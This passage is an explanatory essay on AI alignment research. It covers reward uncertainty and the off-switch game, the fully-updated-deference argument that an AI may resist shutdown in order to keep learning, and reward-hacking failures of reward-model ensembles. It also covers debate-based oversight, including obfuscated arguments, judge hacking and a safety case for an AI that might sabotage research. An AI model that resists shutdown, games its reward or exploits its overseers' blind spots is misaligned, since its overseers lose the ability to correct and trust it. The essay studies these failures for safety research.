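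Asking less is good for the user in these games because the payoffs represent exactly what the user wants. Garber and colleagues warn that a real payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so an assistant that maximises it while bypassing them could do harm.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns this possibility into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment.

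Suppose an AI system considers two reward functions (Yudkowsky calls them utility functions) equally likely to be correct. Each scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the system believes that people know which is correct and act on it. The system has three options.

- It can hedge, by pursuing a compromise that scores 0.5 under either function.
- It can shut down and leave people in control. People know what they want but are less capable than the system, so it expects them to score 0.7.
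- It can avoid shutdown, study people until it is 95% likely to identify the correct function, and then pursue that function. If this scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the expected score is 0.95.

The system prefers shutdown to hedging, as advocates of reward uncertainty hope. But it prefers learning to either, and shutting down now would prevent it from learning. It would choose shutdown only if it expected to identify the correct function less than 70% of the time.

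One might try to restore deference by convincing the system that it can't learn which function is correct. Yudkowsky argues that this undermines the reason for deferring. The system expects people to do well only because it believes their behaviour depends on the correct function, and if their behaviour does depend on it, the system can learn the function by watching them. If no observation could show which function is correct, the system would maximise the average of the two and would have no reason to think that people could do better.

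### A prior that excludes the true values

If one of the two functions describes what people want, resisting shutdown benefits them, since they get 0.95 instead of 0.7. The serious case is when neither function is right, because the system then starts by giving the correct function a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise that probability, so the system will converge on whichever wrong function fits people's behaviour better.

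The last column below supposes that people value almost nothing about what the system would then produce.

| Option | The system's estimate | True score if the prior includes people's values | True score if it excludes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Accept shutdown | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Learn, then act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The system's estimates are the same in both cases, so it makes the same choice. When people rush to switch it off, it can treat this as evidence for one of its two candidates or as a human mistake, but it can't conclude that both candidates are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It wants to learn which colour that is, but it is already certain that people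 want paperclips.

Yudkowsky adds that this can happen before the system has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually want to act without human interference, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown. It would have a similar reason to stop people from replacing its prior with one that leads to a different conclusion.

### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Ivan Vendrov replied that this is a problem with the prior, not with deference. Any advocate of reward uncertainty would agree that the prior must give the true values some probability. Vendrov points out that such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract, for example the Solomonoff prior, the standard prior based on program length. A practical system that reasoned this way might be intractably hard to build, but Vendrov regards that as a separate problem. Once the prior includes the true values, a system that resists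 shutdown is either right that shutting it down would leave people worse off, or mistaken. More capable systems should make fewer such mistakes.

One commenter objected that the prior partly determines what counts as a mistake, so a system with a bad prior would not be mistaken by its own standards. Another asked how a system's observations would change the probability of each program. The second question is harder for Vendrov to answer, because a Solomonoff prior over reward functions doesn't include an error model. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a system without one could give the true values a positive probability and still never find them, however much it observed.

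Paul Christiano replied to Vendrov that the objection matters because many researchers had hoped that AI systems that accept correction would spare them from writing down a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data. These researchers expect any prior to be wrong, or expect human behaviour not to determine human values. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about rewards doesn't remove the need for such a procedure, because a system that has finished learning stops deferring whether or not it has learned the right thing. Christiano sees this as another form of the easy goal inference problem. Vendrov largely agreed, and had already left open whether reward uncertainty is real progress or a wrong-way reduction.

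The hidden-model argument is therefore right about the strong version of the promise. Reward uncertainty spares developers from writing out human values, which could save a lot of work. Yudkowsky himself thinks that a rule for learning values from evidence could be much simpler than the values it would produce. But developers still have to specify in that rule how evidence about people bears on what they value, which is the modelling problem.

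A weaker claim might still hold. Christiano reports that Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, accepts that the problem may be hard in the limit but hopes that cognitive science will keep pace with AI, so that developers always have a model of people good enough for the systems they are building at the time. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a stopgap for a short period, or if AI automates much of cognitive science. Vendrov thinks even a stopgap would be very valuable, because people could safely use more capable systems while they look for something better. This would still depend on someone noticing when the current model is no longer good enough.

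Hadfield-Menell discussed the same objection on Filan's podcast, AXRP. He said that if developers had set up the inference correctly and the system had truly resolved its uncertainty, they would arguably not need an off switch. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational maximisers in the limit.

### Errors that more learning does not correct

A system can also have a good prior and go wrong because of an error elsewhere. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and people know which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 90% of cases the AI system has the correct formula, so it has good reason to follow people's advice. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the system believes the risky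 action is worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty system is still uncertain about θ and still treats people's orders as evidence about it. But nothing people tell it can change its decision, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Even if everyone does their best, the expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. The theorem about deference doesn't apply, because it assumes the system's beliefs are correct given its evidence.

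Carey then tries several repairs.

- Giving people a shutdown command achieves nothing by itself, because the faulty system sees no reason to obey it.
- If engineers hard-code obedience to the command, people can order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys. This raises the expected value to 0.9.
- If the system can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty version will do so, and the expected value is negative again.
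- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty system comply, but the working one shuts down as well, so the game is worth 0.
- Paying the system exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the command has a small cost, and fails if it brings a small benefit.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible. He wants a small module that engineers can verify, and a system that has no incentive to remove or evade that module even when the system's reward function or prior is wrong. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't give a design. This approach would avoid more of the modelling problem than reward uncertainty does, because checking that a module obeys a command requires no theory of human error. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach by making deference a separate objective that ranks above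 the system's task and doesn't have to follow from uncertainty about that task.

This kind of failure can occur even if programmers mistype nothing. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about experiments with Smitha Milli in which an AI was repeatedly ordered to take one of ten actions but was free to choose another. Irrelevant features in the AI's model of the reward did little harm, because it learned to ignore them. When relevant features were missing, the AI could become "confidently wrong", and in some cases it disobeyed the first order. Filan asked whether an AI could distinguish a person who is being irrational from one who is responding to something the AI can't represent. Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it can't, unless someone adds assumptions about what the person values.

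Another obstacle is that nobody writes the priors of current language models. Training selects a network for how it behaves on the training data, and a network that is uncertain about what people want may behave the same on that data as one that isn't.

### Choosing a model of the person

How far people can correct a robot also depends on how it interprets them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. It needs two more blocks, either both at the side or one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone.

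Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot gives it a probability of 30%. The person puts a block at the side. Anyone who wanted the first shape would have done this, but so would half of those who wanted the second, so the probability rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. The robot therefore puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put the first block on top, the result would have been worse, because the robot would have ruled out the first shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, no move by the person can correct it.

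Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their moves to inform it. The robot infers that someone who wants the second shape would put a block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. This robot can be corrected from any starting belief, and they argue that it gives people more control even if the assumption is inaccurate. But the robot still relies on an assumption about people, so a person who wants the second shape and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot will now get the wrong shape.

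In the largest practical test so far, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025, *AssistanceZero*) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses each person had in mind. They state that the method requires a model of how people respond, and they compared eight such models. The two that assumed people act close to optimally predicted real players poorly. Models that imitated 18 recorded sessions by five players predicted individual actions well but built houses too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning.

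With one of these combined models simulating the person, the assistant reduced that person's actions from about 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players noticed that after they removed one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed others like them.

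This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from corrections when it has a reasonable model of the person, and that building such a model can take little data. Eighteen sessions were enough partly because Laidlaw and colleagues had shown each player which house to build, so they knew the goal behind every recorded action. The houses used for training and testing also came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was unlikely to exclude what the players wanted.

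## Using disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty

To make a language model cautious about uncertain rewards, developers first have to find out which rewards are uncertain. They usually train an ensemble of reward models on the same human comparisons, each starting from a different random seed, and lower the reward for outputs on which the models disagree. This method seems to require neither a prior over what people want nor a model of the mistakes raters make.

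### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same question. Answer X gets 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 2.5, while answer Y gets 5, 5, 5, 1 and −1. The developer has to combine each answer's five scores into a single reward.

| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 | Y |
| Minimum | 1.5 | −1.0 | X |
| Mean minus a quarter of the variance | 1.97 | 1.0 | X |

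The last two rules are pessimistic, because they treat disagreement as a reason to expect less. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the developer's beliefs about an answer's reward with gloomier ones, but pays k times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs. The lowest total the adversary can achieve is

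−k ln(average of exp(−score / k))

When k is very large, the penalty for changing the beliefs is too high and the formula gives the mean. When k is close to zero, it gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2k, and exactly that if the developer's beliefs follow a normal distribution. With k = 2, the full formula gives answer Y about 1.4 and the approximation gives it 1.0. With k = 0.5, the approximation gives −5, which no mixture of the five scores could produce because it is lower than all of them.

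Choosing a rule for combining the models' scores means assuming something about the reward. Using the mean assumes that uncertainty is harmless, using the minimum makes sense if the models could be wrong by any amount, and penalising variance assumes a roughly normal spread. A variance estimated from five models is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71% of the true variance. Most importantly, as Hahami and colleagues point out, the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks real uncertainty about the reward.

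### What correlation does to averaging

The case for ensembles is easiest to see with the mean. Write each model's score for an output as q + e_j, where q is the true quality and e_j is the error of model j. Suppose that there are J models, that each error averages zero and has variance s², and that the average correlation between two models' errors is r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances that average rs², and taking the mean divides the total by J²:

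Var(mean error) = (Js² + J(J − 1)rs²) / J² = s²(1/J + (J − 1)r/J)

For five models with s² = 1 and r = 0.6, the variance is 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68. With independent errors, it would be 0.2. The five correlated models are therefore equivalent to about one and a half independent ones (1/0.68 ≈ 1.5). Adding more models makes little difference, because the first term shrinks towards zero but the second approaches rs², so the variance never falls below 0.6. Even a thousand such models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula applies to any group of evaluators, including AI systems that check each other's research.

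*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for accuracy. If each model is right 84% of the time and the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, five models together are right about 89% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise that above about 90%. Five models with independent errors would be right almost 99% of the time.

The remaining error matters more when a developer searches for high scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses a developer who generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, that answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean error. With 32 answers, this limit is 2.6 for a single model, 2.2 for the five correlated models and 1.2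 for five independent ones, and all three limits rise as the developer generates more answers.

### An experiment with 25 reward models

How much the errors of real reward models overlap depends on how the models differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of text the model sees. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

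The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, so two models that agree about a pair of answers can appear to disagree if one scores both answers ten points higher. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training for the first two tasks to keep the scores close to zero.

On new examples from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models diverged when used to select outputs or to train the model producing them. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared a pretraining run were more alike and tended to overestimate the same outputs.

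The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick the best of many summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

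The best ensemble removed about a third of the losses. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models and might have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a general language model as the evaluator. Its ratings also favoured ensembles, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made outputs worse.

Some failures persisted in every ensemble. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so measuring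 their disagreement did not detect the failures.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Using models from different developers may not prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it according to how confident four models from different families were, on average, that its solutions were correct. Training progressed more smoothly than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising.

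A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) applies when a developer draws reward models independently from the same training process and trains a language model as well as possible on their mean. As the number of reward models grows, the language model approaches the policy that is best according to the process's average reward function. This policy is ideal if that average equals the true reward, but if the process has a bias, it is the best policy for the biased reward instead.

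If a code reviewer never notices a kind of flaw, every reward model trained on the reviewer's verdicts will learn to overlook it, whatever its random seed. Using different pretraining runs can help with extrapolation errors, but it can't correct a mistake that appears consistently in the training data.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope to detect shared errors by analysing the scores more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let h be any rule that assigns a number to each output and averages zero over all of them. Suppose the true quality is q + h instead of q, and each model's error is e_j − h instead of e_j. Then each score is

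(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

which is what it was before. The differences between models are also the same, so any measure of their disagreement is too. But the error of the mean has changed by h, which could be almost anything. No calculation that uses only the scores can therefore separate true quality from an error that all the models share.

To illustrate the proof with the two programs from the code review, suppose five reward models all score program A 1.39 higher than program B. The scores may be correct. Or every model may overrate A by 1 and underrate B by 1 (h is −1 for A and +1 for B), in which case A's true lead is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, so B is better. A single reviewer's verdicts left the same ambiguity, and training five models on those verdicts has not reduced it.

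Disagreement does provide some information. If we measure it by the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean, then for any output

average squared error of the models = disagreement + (error of the mean)²

because each model's error is the error of the mean plus that model's distance from the mean, and those distances add up to zero. Disagreement is therefore a lower limit on the models' average squared error. For answer Y it is 6.4, so some of the models must be badly wrong whatever Y's true quality is. For answer X it is only 0.1, but the five models could all be wrong by ten points in the same direction.

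If every model's errors have the same variance s², then the average disagreement over many outputs and the variance of the models' mean error add up to s². With five models and s² = 1, how that total divides between the two depends only on the correlation between the models' errors.

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
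| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members agree most has the least accurate mean. Within a single ensemble, however, the mean could be less accurate on outputs where the members disagree more. If some outputs are hard to judge in every respect, the models may have both larger individual errors and larger shared errors on them, and disagreement would then be a useful sign of both. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Afrin and Shihab cite a study of language reward models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

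The hidden-model argument therefore applies to the claim that a score is trustworthy when the models agree. That claim holds only if the models' shared errors are small wherever the models agree. Developers can't determine this from the scores, so they need other evidence.

### Measuring quality from outside

Comparing the ensemble with a better judge outside it does not isolate the ensemble's shared error, because the judge makes errors too. Suppose the judge's score is q + n, where its error n has variance 0.5 and is independent of the ensemble's errors. Measured against this judge, each model j appears to have the error e_j − n. Since n is the same for every model, it looks exactly like a shared error. The variance of the mean error would appear to be 0.68 + 0.5 = 1.18, and the data would not show how much of it came from the judge.

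Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two outside measures, with errors n₁ and n₂. Let E be the error of the ensemble's mean. The developer calculates the apparent error E − n₁ against one measure and E − n₂ against the other, and takes the covariance of the two:

Cov(E − n₁, E − n₂) = Var(E) − Cov(E, n₂) − Cov(n₁, E) + Cov(n₁, n₂)

If n₁ and n₂ are independent of each other and of E, the last three terms are zero and only the variance of the mean error remains. In the example, this gives the correct value of 0.68.

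This remedy replaces an assumption about the ensemble with an assumption about the outside measures. If the outside measures' errors have a covariance of 0.3 with each other but none with the ensemble's, the estimate rises from 0.68 to 0.98, which is a false alarm. An error shared by the ensemble and both outside measures is more dangerous. Suppose the error that the five models share, with a variance of 0.6, is also present in full in both outside measures. The estimate is then 0.68 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.08, which makes the ensemble look excellent only because the outside measures have the same error.

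The assumption is still much weaker than a full model of human error, because the developer needs to know only that the mistakes are unrelated, not what they are. Afrin and Shihab consider it most credible when the two measures work in different ways, such as an exact check of a maths answer and a separate AI judge. It is harder to defend for tasks without checkable answers. Two AI judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on a set of school maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

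Estimates from real data can also be too imprecise to use. Afrin and Shihab turned their method into a guarantee about the error of the highest-scoring answer, and tried it on the maths problems with 80 pairs of answers. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs was about 0.61, so the guarantee was true but too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

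In an earlier test, they had measured four reward models from three families against one outside judge and found them equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. By their own argument, random errors by the judge would make this figure too low, while any errors it shared with the four models would make it too high.

### The prior behind the spread

An ensemble also needs something to make its members differ where there is no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer studied this problem in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for agents that must explore to find rewards. A common way to build an ensemble is to train each member on a different random sample of the data. But if an agent has never received a reward, every sample contains only zeros, and all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, so that they agree even about places the agent has never visited.

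Osband and colleagues add a different fixed, randomly chosen function to the predictions of each member of an ensemble. Training can't change this function, so each member learns a correction that makes the total fit the data. With enough training, the members agree on the data they have seen. Elsewhere, their predictions depend on the random functions and on how each network generalises.

For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure is exactly equivalent to Bayesian inference, with the random functions as draws from the prior. Suppose a response's reward is a weight for politeness times how polite it is, plus a weight for lists times how many lists it has. The data consist of 100 ratings of responses with one unit of politeness and no lists, each with a noise variance of 1. If both weights have a prior variance of V, then after training their variances across a large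 ensemble are

politeness: 1 / (100 + 1/V)

lists: V

Raising V from 1 to 4 leaves the spread for politeness at about 0.01, because the data determine that weight. The spread for lists rises from 1 to 4, because the data contain nothing about lists. The developer's choice of V therefore determines how much the models disagree on a response full of lists.

The choice of prior function has large practical effects. In one of Osband and colleagues' tasks, an agent must accept a small penalty at every step before it reaches a reward. Only the ensemble with random prior functions could solve the larger versions, and its success depended on the scale of those functions. Changing the scale also changed how the agent behaved in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Osband and colleagues leave open what kinds of prior function are appropriate.

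Reward models for language involve similar choices. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, describes ensembles that keep their members diverse by pulling each one towards its own random starting weights. The developer has to choose the strength of this pull, which affects how much the members disagree about unfamiliar outputs. It can be tuned on held-out data, but those examples come from the same source as the training data and may not resemble what a language model produces when optimised for high scores.

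The critic is right that a prior remains, but it assumes much less than a prior over human values would. Nobody has to list what people care about, and random functions are easy to generate. They don't help with the reviewer's blind spot, however, because they produce disagreement where data is missing, and there the reviewer supplies plenty of data that is consistently wrong.

### Assuming that uncertainty tracks error

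Several recent methods use a measure of uncertainty to decide how much to trust each reward. Their proofs and experiments depend on assumptions about how uncertainty relates to error, and some papers state these assumptions openly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards when models in an ensemble disagree about an action's value or when annotators disagree about its reward. The paper explicitly assumes that the expected gap between the learned and true rewards is at most some increasing function of both kinds of disagreement. This bound is useful only if it is small when the models agree and the annotators agree, which means assuming that they don't share a large error. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks, but the annotators were simulated too, so the result doesn't show whether disagreement between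 real people reveals where their ratings are wrong.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use one reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. They address a weakness in a common training method that generates several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip, and a long, repetitive response scores 20. This raises the average of the four responses to 9, so training discourages a good response that scored 8. Their method gives less weight to responses with a wide predicted range, and it reduced reward hacking on three sets of preference data.

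Pan and colleagues set the width of the ranges using held-out examples with known ratings. They prove that a range designed to contain the true reward 90% of the time will do so, on average, if the new response and the held-out examples are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing any probabilities. This condition may not hold during reinforcement learning, which changes the model's responses. Pan and colleagues themselves motivate their method by noting that training produces responses unlike those the reward model has seen. The proof also treats the held-out ratings as the true rewards, so if raters overlook a flaw, the ranges will predict their mistaken ratings rather than the response's actual quality.

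*RewardUQ* checked uncertainty estimates directly against human preferences. It compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, and none was consistently best. The size of the underlying language model, and whether it had already been trained to judge responses, mattered more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* didn't test whether better uncertainty estimates prevent reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

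### What ensembles do improve

A developer who claims only that five reward models are better than one needs none of these assumptions about agreement, and doesn't have to know how correlated the models' errors are. The formula for the variance of the mean error never gives more than s², because a correlation can't exceed 1. If the models are about equally accurate, their average is at least as accurate as one chosen at random, and more accurate unless their errors are perfectly correlated.

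The experiments support this weaker claim. Eisenstein and colleagues found an improvement, and so did Afrin and Shihab, who tested every combination of five reward models on 120 maths problems, with 32 candidate answers for each. The mean of all five picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models did on average. This is a useful gain when so few answers are correct. None of the more elaborate rules they tried, including the minimum and a penalty for uncertainty, was clearly better than the mean at picking correct answers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, too, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

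The similarities between an ensemble's members matter more than how the developer combines their scores. Varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning, but it takes a lot of compute because each extra member needs its own pretraining run.

A developer can also use strong disagreement to choose which outputs to send to a specialist, since at least some of the models must be wrong about them. Disagreement is less reliable for choosing which new comparisons to collect, as Gleave and Irving found that it worked no better than random selection. Specialists who see only the disputed outputs will never find the errors that all the models share, so they also need to check a random sample of the outputs on which the models agree.

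## Debate and the reliability of its judge

Reward models trained on the same verdicts tend to agree even where they are wrong. In debate, two equally capable AI systems instead argue for opposite answers to a question, a judge decides which was more convincing, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is meant to let judges reach true answers on subjects they don't understand, without a theory of how the debaters work.

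The program with the faulty folder check shows why debate might succeed. A reviewer who reads the code alone will probably approve it. In a debate, Alice argues that the program is safe and Bob argues that it isn't. Bob can win by suggesting a test the reviewer would never have thought of, using a second folder whose name begins the same way as the safe one's. The reviewer can try that name in a minute and see the check fail.

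Debate works only if honest arguments have an advantage with the judge, meaning that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers modest support for this, though its questions were subjective and had no correct answers. How convincing a lie is also depends on the judge. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers who proposed debate warned early on that people tend to believe what they want to hear, and that some people are probably better judges than others.

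### One path through a large argument

The 2018 paper compares debate to an interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover, which may lie, and still arrives at the right answer. Debate uses two competing provers.

Suppose Alice supports her claim with ten smaller claims that together imply it. Bob picks the one he considers weakest, Alice supports that one with ten more, and they continue for 20 rounds, until they reach a statement simple enough for the judge to check. The complete argument would contain 10²⁰ such statements, but the judge checks only one. If Alice's main claim is false, at least one of her ten supporting claims is false too. If Bob can find a false one in every round, he will lead the judge to a false statement. If the main claim is true, Alice can give true supporting claims in every round, so Bob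 has no false claim to pick.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the formal result that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE for a judge limited to polynomial time. The number of steps such a judge takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

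The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge evaluates the final statement correctly. Real debaters and judges don't meet these conditions, for different reasons, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Before language models could debate well, researchers at OpenAI tested the method with people as debaters. According to a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), these studies showed that dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous language or obfuscation. Cross-examination helps against ambiguity by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which can't adapt its answers to what happened later.

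Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the harder problem, obfuscated arguments, in 2020. Alice might present a hundred-step argument that a program is safe, with an error in one step. Bob has good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because similar programs have failed, but he can't tell which step is wrong. If he challenges one at random, he has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise the debate ends at a correct step and Alice wins. She may not know where the error is either. Finding it can take more computing power than any debater has, even if producing the argument took little.

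Even a judge who never made a mistake would side with Alice 99 times in 100, so modelling human values and errors perfectly wouldn't prevent this failure.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to locate the error.

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
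2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable it is that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that smaller claim, and the process repeats until a person can answer directly.

In the example, Bob can give each of the hundred steps a 99% probability of being correct, so he expects one error somewhere. Alice now has to show that he is wrong about a particular step. If she picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, the step will be correct 99% of the time, as he estimated. Even if she planted the error herself and avoids it, the steps she picks will be correct 100% of the time, only one percentage point above his estimate.

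Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, under a condition called stability. An argument is stable if very small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the verdict on the whole. The hundred-step argument is unstable because, if every step is needed and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). Bob could cast doubt on a sound argument like this by lowering the probability of each step by one percentage point, and Alice would struggle to prove he had done it. By contrast, if a conclusion follows from any two of three independent lines of evidence, and each is 99% likely to be right, the conclusion is 99.97% likely.

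The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without it, Alice may fail to establish something true, but the rules still give her no incentive to argue for something false. Stability is a condition on arguments, not people, so developers could study it without a theory of human error. All of this assumes that the person at the end of the debate answers correctly.

### The judge in a safety case

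A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. They proposed to train the system through debate. Their case rests on four claims:

- the system has become good at debate
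- being good at debate means that it is mostly honest
- it won't become much less honest during use, because training continues
- the setting can tolerate some errors

The first claim requires evidence that the system isn't deliberately avoiding better strategies during training, such as pointing out a flaw in an opponent's argument. One critic replied that guaranteeing this in the worst case could be nearly as hard as aligning the system, which is a hidden-model argument about a different problem. The second claim depends on the judge, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) acknowledges that systematic human error is a weak point of the sketch.

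Random errors by the judge matter less than systematic ones, because several people can judge similar questions. Debaters can exploit systematic errors. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argued that debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots, which researchers call judge hacking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI-written research, optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

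### A limit on errors instead of a model of them

Irving proposes assuming only that the judge doesn't make too many errors, and nothing about where those errors are. He starts from an ideal procedure that would ask people a huge number of simple questions and combine their answers. The result would be safe if people answered every question correctly, but there are far too many questions to ask in practice, so debate serves as a shortcut.

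The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose a set of questions and replace the person's answers to them with anything he likes, provided that a question drawn from μ has at most an ε chance of being in the set.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives any overwriting that the rule allows. Her victories are trustworthy because Bob is free to choose the questions that people get wrong and correct their answers. An argument that survives every permitted change survives that correction too, so a judge who made no errors would also have accepted it. But some true statements fail, because Bob may also overwrite correct answers.

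Bob can't write down his whole set, because there are too many possible questions. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination. At the start, the developers take a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and ask Cliff whether he would reject a given answer. They reset Cliff after each question, so his choices can't shift as the debate goes on. They also sample questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers, which they can do without knowing the right ones. If ε is 1% and Cliff keeps to the limit, he will reject about ten or fewer in a typical sample of 1,000.

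Irving points out that Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Debaters with limited computing power can also consider only sets of questions they can describe efficiently. He expects that something useful can still be proved for such debaters, but he isn't confident.

### When every question falls in the bad 1%

The choice of μ matters as much as the choice of ε. It could be the distribution of questions people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving warns that these can be very different.

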